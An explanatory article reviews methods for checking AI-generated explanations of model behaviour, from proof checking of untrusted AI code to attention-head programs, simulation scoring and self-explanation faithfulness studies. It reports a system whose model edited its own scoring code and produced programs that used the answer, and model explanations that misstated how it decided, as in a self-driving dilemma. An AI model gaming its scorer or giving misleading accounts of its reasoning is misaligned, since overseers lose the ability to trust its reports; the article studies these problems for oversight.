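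Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose replacing testing with proof. An untrusted AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a simple proof checker confirms each step. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is mechanical, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of Python. A checker that works correctly will not accept a false theorem, however clever or dishonest the AI is. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

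A proof covers every input, including those that no test would reach, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the rules he gave GPT-5.4 mini. The resulting program would still have lost, even with a flawless proof that it followed those rules. The commenter on Barstad's essay made the general point that finding the right specification is one of the hardest parts of formal verification, and that it is even harder to hand this task over to an untrusted AI.

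Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They reason that if a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This argument applies to the system as formally described, so the description must also match the hardware and its surroundings. They list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the problems still to solve.

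For the beam, a proof could guarantee that program A always returns twice the load, but not that steel behaves that way. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions like this one. The programme also plans to check assumptions while a system is running, by comparing new observations with the model's predictions. An engineer who added the load gradually would see the beam sag 18 mm at 6 tonnes instead of the predicted 12 mm, and could stop.

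## How well do AI-written programs reproduce what a model does?

AI-written programs can closely reproduce many parts of a language model and some simple behaviours of whole models. But very different programs often fit equally well, and some of the best fits are for parts that could be removed with little effect on the model. Testing these programs is easier than testing an explanation of a physical object, because a checker can run the model on almost any input and compare its output with the program's. It is harder to decide what counts as a good match.

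### Turning an attention head into Python

Hayes and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models that are tiny by 2026 standards (BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B). For every sentence, a head produces a table of weights with one row and one column per token. Each row shows how much one token draws on each token in the sentence, and its weights add up to 1. The program has to predict this table from the text alone.

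The following function is an illustration of about the simplest program that could pass.

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    weights = np.zeros((n, n))
    weights[:, 0] = 1
    return weights
```

It gives all the weight in every row to the first token, and many real heads nearly do the same. Programs for other heads need some grammatical information. In *ViewLLM*, an earlier stage of the project, Hayes, Andreas and Li give an example that spreads each word's weight evenly over the words grammatically linked to it.

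The procedure has seven steps:

1. *Record.* The researchers ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and saved the weights of every head.
2. *Summarise.* They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed the pairs of tokens involved in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. *Generate.* Claude wrote Python functions to reproduce the pattern, using standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
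4. *Score.* The researchers ran each function and compared its weights with the real ones. A function that did not run scored zero.
5. *Refine.* Claude saw the sentences on which its top function had done best and worst, and revised the function once.
6. *Select.* The researchers kept whichever version did better on held-out stories.
7. *Replace.* They put the program's weights in place of the head's while the model was running.

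Writing the programs cost about $150 in total, or roughly nine cents per head.

The score in steps 4 to 6 is the intersection over union (IoU). For true weights A and predicted weights Â, it is

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over every pair of tokens. Suppose the true weights in one row are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function above predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller number in each pair is 0.7, 0 and 0, which adds up to 0.7. The larger is 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which adds up to 1.3. The score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

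This program scored only 0.54 on IoU even though it put 70% of the weight in the right place. When both rows add up to 1, an overlap of m gives a score of m/(2 − m), so a score of 0.79 means that about 88% of the weight is right. However, IoU treats all weight as equally important. If this head's useful work depends on the token with a weight of 0.2, the program misses that work entirely.

The best available program for each head scored 69% on average for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT, in which tokens can also draw on later tokens, was the hardest to match. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because each head in a larger model does a narrower task, which makes it easier to describe. Their other results make this trend less certain. The abstract gives a median of at most 70%, many heads scored below 40%, and an appendix describes Llama-3B's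 matches as only moderate compared with GPT-2's.

The programs clearly do better than weights chosen at random or spread evenly. The five-line function above would be a harder baseline to beat, because programs that favour the first token were the best match for most heads in GPT-2's early layers. Comparing the more elaborate programs with it would show how much they add.

### A program written for a different head

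The best program for a head was rarely the one Claude had written for it. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best match was a program written for another head. Searching the whole library raised the mean score by 0.15 for GPT-2 and by 0.39 for TinyLlama, and the gain for TinyLlama was more than half of its final score.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that some of the programs are general enough to describe many heads. They also conclude that Claude seldom worked out a head's pattern from that head's own data, and that the search made up for it. This need not worry a checker, because how well a program fits held-out text doesn't depend on which head Claude wrote it for.

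If one program is the best match for dozens of heads, it describes what they have in common but not how they differ. A small set of programs accounts for most of Llama-3B, and Hayes and colleagues say that these identify the right family for most heads but not the particular variant. Someone who reads that a head mostly draws on the first token still doesn't know why the model has so many such heads, or what this head does the rest of the time.

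### Replacing a head and deleting it

A high score shows that the weights match, but not whether the match matters for the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, and measured the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts real text about as well as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens each time. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% in the best case, for example from 10 to 11.6.

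To judge whether that increase is small, the researchers changed the same heads in two other ways. In one, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that favours the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The model is therefore sensitive to bad programs, so a program can fail the replacement test.

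Hayes and colleagues also compared replacing heads with programs to deleting the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion did more damage than replacement at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted, so the programs had little or no advantage at the point where the paper reports its headline figure. Hayes and colleagues think the easiest heads to match are mostly "attention sinks", which put nearly all their weight on one token and contribute little to the output. A program can describe such a head accurately, but the model would run almost as well with the head deleted.

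The researchers also gave the altered models six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads with programs did not significantly lower the scores. Hayes and colleagues say that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do, but the deletion results don't support so strong a claim. Deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and roughly a third in TinyLlama. If deleting a head barely changes the scores, the scores can't show that a program does the head's job. The heads replaced later provide better evidence because programs did beat deletion there, although those programs were less accurate copies.

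Even a program that reproduced a head's weights perfectly would explain only part of the head. The weights determine which tokens the head takes information from. Another set of learned numbers, which the researchers did not replace, determines what information it takes and passes on.

The share of heads that programs can replace is a poor measure of how much of the model people understand. Work on the easy heads can still be useful. Hayes and colleagues point out that a head the model doesn't need for its predictions may capture features that help researchers predict how well the model generalises.

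### Short programs for whole behaviours

A program can also describe what a whole model does on one task, without referring to the model's parts. Tey and Jiang tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project. They gave Gemini a house's cost, floor area and distance from a school, and asked whether to buy it. Their method used 100 answers to produce a program with a single rule: buy if the cost is under 150,000, the area is over 1,000 square feet and the distance is over 0.2. The program's answers matched Gemini's on 87% of held-out cases.

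Whether 87% is good depends on how often Gemini recommended buying, which Tey and Jiang do not report. If Gemini recommended against buying 85% of the houses, a program that always returned "no" would score 85%. There would then be little reason to trust the exact thresholds, or their odd implication that Gemini advises against houses very close to a school.

In their other example, Tey and Jiang asked Gemini to pick its favourite of two numbers. A program that always returns the second number matched Gemini's choice 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They call this preference a recency bias. With 100 test cases, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the preference is probably real, but more than a quarter of Gemini's choices go against it. Offering each pair in both orders would test the bias directly. If position matters, Gemini should often choose 8 from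 "3, 8" and 3 from "8, 3".

Nobody knows the true rule behind Gemini's answers, so Tey and Jiang also tested their method on 11 hidden programs whose code they had, including one that converts marks into grades. They trained a small model to write a matching program from 100 examples of inputs and outputs, and it reproduced 91% of the outputs on new inputs. A different model, which had to choose its own test inputs over up to five turns, reproduced 61% of the outputs after training, up from 28% before.

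Tey and Jiang treat the drop from 0.91 to 0.61 as a measure of how hard it is to choose good tests. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because the models differed in size and training, and the 0.91 uses the best training step for each program, while the 0.61 comes from programs the model had never trained on. Both models were also far weaker than a helper from late 2026.

On the grade program, the models tended to get the structure right but misplace the boundaries, for example by starting the A grade at 90 instead of 93. That mistake shows up only for marks from 90 to 92, and a random sample may contain none. After training, the model that chose its own inputs tried more edge cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists.

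### Comparing code with prose

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, also tested whether AI systems could choose informative inputs. It contains more than 2,000 functions built to resemble parts of neural networks. An AI agent could run each function on any inputs it chose and then had to explain it in both code and prose. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

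The agents tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders and their relatives. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of which were related to the function's topic, GPT-4's score on functions of this kind rose from 56% to 89%.

For functions that transform text, GPT-4's prose descriptions scored 82% and its programs 23%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the tests were different. A program had to return exactly the right text. To score a prose description, another language model read it and picked the matching example out of three, so guessing alone would score 33%.

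One of the functions moves the last letter of a word one place along the alphabet and then reverses the word, which turns "apple" into "flppa". Suppose GPT-4 notices only the reversal. Its program returns "elppa" and fails. Its prose description is "reverses the word", and the judge has to match this to "flppa", "APPLE" or "bpple". The judge picks "flppa", the closest to a reversal, so the incomplete description passes. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the prose test is easier to pass. Much of the gap could therefore come from the difference between the tests, and a fair comparison would require readers of the prose to write out the exact result.

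GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem with the comparison still applies, because requiring explanations to be code usually raises the standard of accuracy as well as changing the format.

### Many programs fit the same behaviour

Psychologists have long used programs to explain how people think, and they now have AI systems write those programs. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) mentions one such project on human behaviour and another on animals. Psychologists can usually observe only behaviour, so they have had to consider carefully what they can conclude when a program fits it well.

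*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 411 people playing 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents with the play of four language models against the same opponents. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, then searched for programs that predicted each player's next move. On games kept out of the search, its programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, and predicted the moves of Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 better than the network did.

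Many programs of very different complexity had almost the same score, so Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts how often each move has followed each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps a table three times as large as Gemini's. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models win more often than people because they keep a more detailed record of the opponent.

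The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. The program for people predicted the language models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were significantly worse than the program for people at predicting people's moves. But the programs for Gemini and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other model's moves almost as well as that model's own program did, so the fit of GPT 5.1's program gives little reason to believe that GPT 5.1 really keeps the larger table.

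*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that a search led by a language model inherits biases from the model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs for rock-paper-scissors, and its training data presumably included a great deal of game theory. All the final programs learn the value of each move and track the opponent, which are standard ideas in that literature. The players may all do both, or Gemini may have kept proposing ideas from its training data. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and do not claim that they show how the players decide.

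One way to deal with rival programs is to keep several. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many programs to predict how someone would move around a small grid, and weighted each by how well it had predicted the moves so far. A program's predicted action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. If there are six actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies the program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02, so each extra mistake leaves a program with 1/45 of the weight it would otherwise have. The forecast for the next move combines the predictions of the programs with the highest weights.

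This method predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did. It did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse on others, such as patrolling clockwise or taking every pink block to a corner. The same programs also worked unchanged in a new layout, though less accurately. The weights show a checker how far the evidence favours one explanation, but a weighted mixture of programs is harder to read than a single program.

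### Finding a match without finding the cause

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a program that reproduces an answer is the right one. It studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. A language model received one wrong answer and the program for the correct rule, then edited up to eight lines of the program to make it produce the wrong answer.

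After the researchers excluded slips and copied grids, the edited programs reproduced 49% of people's wrong answers. They also reproduced between 51% and 63% of those from two AI models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each of these programs fits an answer that the helper had already seen, so the results don't show whether the programs can predict new answers. For half of the matched human answers, at least two different programs reproduced the same answer.

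A program could count as matching an answer without reproducing the puzzle's own examples, so those examples offer a further test. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, and the program for that mistake gives the correct result on the first two examples but not the third. Someone could plausibly have found this shortcut and stopped checking. But only about 23% of the matched human answers had programs that got any of the examples right. The other programs fail on every example the person was shown, which makes them less convincing as accounts of that person's reasoning.

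LeGris and colleagues tested whether the method finds the true cause of a mistake by writing 148 faulty programs and giving the method only the resulting grids. When allowed up to three edits, it found a program that matched the grids in all but one case. However, it recovered the original program only 62 to 65% of the time across all settings.

In one example, the solver has to expand single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour, and the faulty answer leaves the centre in the old colour. One program reproduces this answer by recolouring only the background cells around the centre, and another does so by omitting the step that fills in the square. Both programs produce the same grid, but in the first explanation the solver applied the right step to too few cells, and in the second it left out a step.

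As with the steel beam, a new test can tell two such programs apart only if their outputs differ on some input and somebody looks for the alternative program. These cases were also easy, since 124 of the 148 mistakes came from changing a single line. The cause of a real mistake could differ much more from the correct program, or might not resemble a program at all.

### When cheating improves the fit

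A program can also score well by using information it should not have. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write programs that predict people's choices in tests of planning, learning and memory. They scored each program by how badly it predicted the choices, plus a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower scores are better.

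Two safeguards limited the search. One rejected programs that broke basic rules, such as by using the choice they were supposed to predict or by drawing random numbers. It also tested whether programs used later events, by altering the later data and checking that earlier predictions stayed the same. The other safeguard removed unneeded adjustable numbers. In one version of the planning test, the average score was 221 with both safeguards and 158 with neither.

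Turning off the safeguards could raise scores, but up to 17.8% of the programs accepted without them gave random results and up to 2.5% used the answer. The scores also varied widely between runs, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that some of the best scores came from programs that broke the rules. In the other version of the planning test, turning off both safeguards brought no improvement.

They also ran GeCCo, an earlier system that lets the language model change the code that computes the score. In each of the three tests, only three of its five final programs were valid. Some of the others used the answer, and some had scoring mistakes, such as probabilities that did not add up to one. A checker should therefore not let the helper change the scoring code. Hayes and colleagues' programs are less able to use the answer, because they receive only the text of a sentence, not the weights they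 must predict.

Kwon and colleagues' learning test shows how a well-fitting program can still be valuable. In the standard account, people learn at different rates from good and bad results. The program the search found uses a single learning rate for both and has people gradually forget the options they haven't chosen. It implies that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to switch to it once it becomes the best. A new experiment could show that this prediction is false, so running one would test the program better than fitting the same data again.

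### Starting from the model's own weights

Researchers can read every number inside an AI model, which gives them evidence they cannot get from people. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses those numbers to derive a program from the model instead of guessing one from its behaviour. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

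The method first translates the whole model into a program that behaves identically, using a simplifying assumption about one of the network's operations. This program is useless to a reader because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then changes parts of the program to find and remove those that make no difference. Finally, it replaces the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a library where possible.

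The resulting program is more likely to describe the model's computation than one fitted to its outputs, because each step comes from something in the model. But the readable version is a simplification, so a checker has to test it against the original like any other program. The method also needs the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Gemini. The experiments used small transformers trained on tasks such as simple algorithms.

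Tey and Jiang suggest treating a program inferred from a model's behaviour as a guess about how the model works internally, then looking for that program inside the model. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could take the program describing how a language model plays rock-paper-scissors, which includes a record of the opponent's moves, and search the model's activations for that record.

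## How is an explanation scored by its predictions?

The score measures how well a reader can use an explanation to predict what the explained neuron or model does. The reader is usually another language model, which predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of a text or how the explained model will answer a new question. Other models predict a current model's behaviour noticeably better when they read its explanations of its own answers, though still far from perfectly. A small study with people found hardly any improvement.

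### Predicting when a neuron is active

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a procedure called simulation scoring in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It gives language models three roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) lay out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*:

1. The subject model, which is the target, reads some text, and the researchers save the neuron's activation on every token.
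2. An explainer model sees the text with those activations and writes a short description of what makes the neuron active.
3. A simulator model sees the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the score.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a correlation of 0 means they are unrelated. The result depends heavily on the text in step 3. For example, EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

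Suppose the test text has 100 tokens and the feature is fully active on four of them, two after "don't" and two after "won't". The narrow description matches two of the four, giving a correlation of 0.70. The broad description matches all four, and it scores 1.0 if the text contains no other "stop" but 0.69 if it contains four others. A test with few cases where the description applies but the feature is inactive, like the ten-excerpt test that Huang and colleagues criticised, therefore makes broad descriptions look better than they are.

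Even with this advantage, OpenAI acknowledged, the vast majority of the GPT-2 XL descriptions scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI also pointed out that a high score does not show what a neuron does. If a neuron is active on full stops, the description "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron helps later parts of the model predict a capital letter or helps count sentences.

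Researchers still use simulation scoring, now mostly for learned features. Li and colleagues define the right description of a feature as the one whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones. They used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection, to train several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested the models on 1,550 features held back from training.

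One test used a language model to rate how closely each new description resembled the Neuronpedia label. Descriptions from a trained copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100. In the other test, simulation scoring, the copy's descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels. The resemblance test treats the label as the right answer, so a description that improves on a poor label loses marks. Simulation scoring avoids this problem by comparing descriptions with the target's activity.

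The method also works on activations that nobody has labelled. Li and colleagues asked their trained models to describe whole activations taken from ordinary text. The copy of Llama scored 0.497. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model with the same training, scored 0.338 at best, and Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, scored 0.211. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to describe its own internals better than other models can.

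### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Simulation scoring requires access to the target's activations. A checker who can see only a model's answers can test an explanation by asking a related question whose answer the explanation predicts. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

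Chen and colleagues tested a property they call counterfactual simulatability. In their procedure, a language model reads an explanation and writes up to ten related questions that the explanation seems to settle. People then work out which answer follows from the explanation and discard any question it doesn't settle. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model being explained. The explanation's precision is the share of these questions to which the model gives the expected answer. If people keep eight questions and the model gives the expected answer to six, the precision is 75%.

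An explanation can be precise but apply only to a handful of nearly identical questions, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations the models wrote before answering were not much more precise than those they wrote afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict. But the measure did distinguish good explanations from bad ones. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

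The 80% figure does not measure how much the explanations contributed. Many of the changed questions have fairly obvious answers, and someone who had seen only the model's original answer might have predicted nearly as many. The remedy is to have an observer predict the model's answer with and without the explanation and compare the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes this comparison from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The observer has to predict the answer to a changed question because the explanation may give away the answer to the original one.

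### How much of the gap an explanation closes

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the simulatability gain. The same gain can mean different things, since an observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible and call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

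Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78. The largest possible gain was 0.30, so the NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations removed. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also a gain of 0.08, but its NSG is 80% because it removes eight errors in ten. An NSG of 0 means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative NSG means that the observer would have done better without them.

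Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with this measure, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven public datasets. In one, the model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. The changed question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. Five language models acted as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

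Using real records avoids two problems with questions written by a language model. Random edits can produce medically impossible patients, and made-up questions can test the model's factual knowledge instead of its reasoning. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues' data, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer can fully understand the explanation and still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

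The explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy without its explanation | Accuracy with its explanation | NSG | Cases where all five observers were wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
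| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models did not do consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest NSG. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made no difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped observers more than the full reasoning trace, which was about five times as long.

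No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because a model sometimes answers the same question differently. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach 78%. The measured NSG was 36%, a little under half of that.

### Whose explanation it is matters less than expected

Part of the gain arose because observers without an explanation were too ready to expect a different answer whenever the patient's details changed. On questions where the model had kept its answer, the five observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Almost any text that argues for the original answer might reduce these errors, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

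Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Average NSG for each family was 30 to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28 to 33% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the replacements came from a stronger model. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

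The advantage looks real but small. Explanations from another model that had seen only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Models may weigh a patient's symptoms similarly, so that one model's reasons are a fair guide to another's. Or the observers may mostly have needed a reason to expect the same answer again. Either way, an NSG of 35% is poor evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning, because a model only guessing at the reasons would have scored about 32%.

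The source of the benefit hardly matters to a checker who only wants to know what the model will do, but the subject of the questions does. The average NSG was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. The explanations from every Gemma 3 model made observers less accurate on the moral dilemmas, and the NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

### A principle that GPT-5.2 did not keep

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believes this explanation will predict that GPT-5.2 goes straight whichever group is in its path. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men.

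All five observers had predicted the opposite. Mayne and colleagues note in a summary of their work that the explanation never mentions gender, yet gender was the only thing that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question. A reader could have studied the explanation closely and still missed the fault, but one further question exposed it.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when every observer who reads it predicts incorrectly. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The term is a little too strong, because some observers might have been wrong even without the explanation, and sometimes the model may have given an unusual answer. But the traffic dilemma shows that at least some of these explanations are highly misleading.

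The other datasets give little support for the idea that models hide their prejudices, as this example might suggest. When the model had to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, changing the person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer dataset, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy nearly doubled the rate of highly misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to put into words how they used the details that mattered to the task. None of the models had an obvious reason to conceal anything, so the results don't show how informative explanations would be from a model that did.

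### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people as well. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models regularly. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a changed question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed question. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

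The study used 50 questions and changed each in seven ways. Three of the versions came from language models told only to write a related question. The other four followed fixed rules: adding a fact, swapping a word for a related one, changing a word like "all" to "some", or altering an assumption behind the question. Hong and Roth scored 100 questions of each kind.

| How the question changed | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
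|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | | 46% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote it | | 58% | 58% |
| Altered assumption | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president | 36% | 40% |
| Added fact | "Is this animal a good pet?" gains the fact that it is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Swapped word | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
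| Changed quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but a difference that small could easily be chance, as could the differences in the individual rows. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, so the explanations left people much surer of predictions that were hardly any better. The instructions may have added to this confidence, because one line described the explanation as the model's reasoning for the changed question, when GPT-4 had written it for the original one.

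The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. They predicted GPT-4's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. One volunteer read in an explanation that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. When the changed question altered a condition that the explanation had not discussed, people had no basis for a prediction. Some explanations misled people with a memorable but irrelevant detail. For example, a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one volunteer to a confident prediction about police officers.

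### Stronger observers gain less

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, which seemed to benefit far more than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and by about 15 for GPT-4.1.

Much of this comes from Hong and Roth counting it as a wrong prediction when a language model declined to guess, while the volunteers always had to choose yes or no. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57% of the questions without the explanation and on 91% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%. Random guesses on the questions it declined would have brought its overall accuracy to about 69% without the explanation and 85% with it, reducing the gain from 33 points to about 16.

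That is still a much larger gain than the volunteers' 2 points, so a language model may be a poor stand-in for a person in this kind of test. On the questions that both answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was better in Chen and colleagues' earlier study, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. A simulator model can also reach the right prediction by a shortcut that no human reader would take.

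The difference between weaker and stronger observers also appears in Mayne and colleagues' results, where every observer had to make a prediction. The three weaker observers improved by 11 to 12 points with the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, because they were already right nearly 80% of the time without them. The NSG formula, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement, narrows the difference but does not remove it. By this measure, Qwen3-32B closed about 34% of the gap and Gemini 3 Flash about 23%.

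The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer, so two explanations can be compared only if the same observer reads both. The score will also tend to fall as observers improve, even if the explanations stay the same. Mayne and colleagues' observers were not the strongest available at the start of 2026, and the explanations would probably have helped a model from the end of that year less. The volunteers' results are more relevant to a human checker, but they come from a single small study of a model that is now several generations old.

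### Testing a description on the brain

The same kind of test can check explanations of things outside the computer, such as the human brain. Language models can predict very well how a person's brain will respond to a story, but the formulas that make these predictions are as hard to understand as the models themselves. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) turned the formulas into short phrases, then scanned people's brains again to test whether the phrases were right.

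The researchers began with recordings of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner that measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, they fitted a formula that predicted its activity from a language model's activations on the same words. They ran the formula on a large set of phrases up to three words long, picked those with the highest predicted activity, and had a language model summarise what these had in common. For one group of voxels, the summary was "food preparation".

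A language model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's description. The three people read these stories in the scanner. If a description was right, its voxel should have been more active during its own paragraph than during the others.

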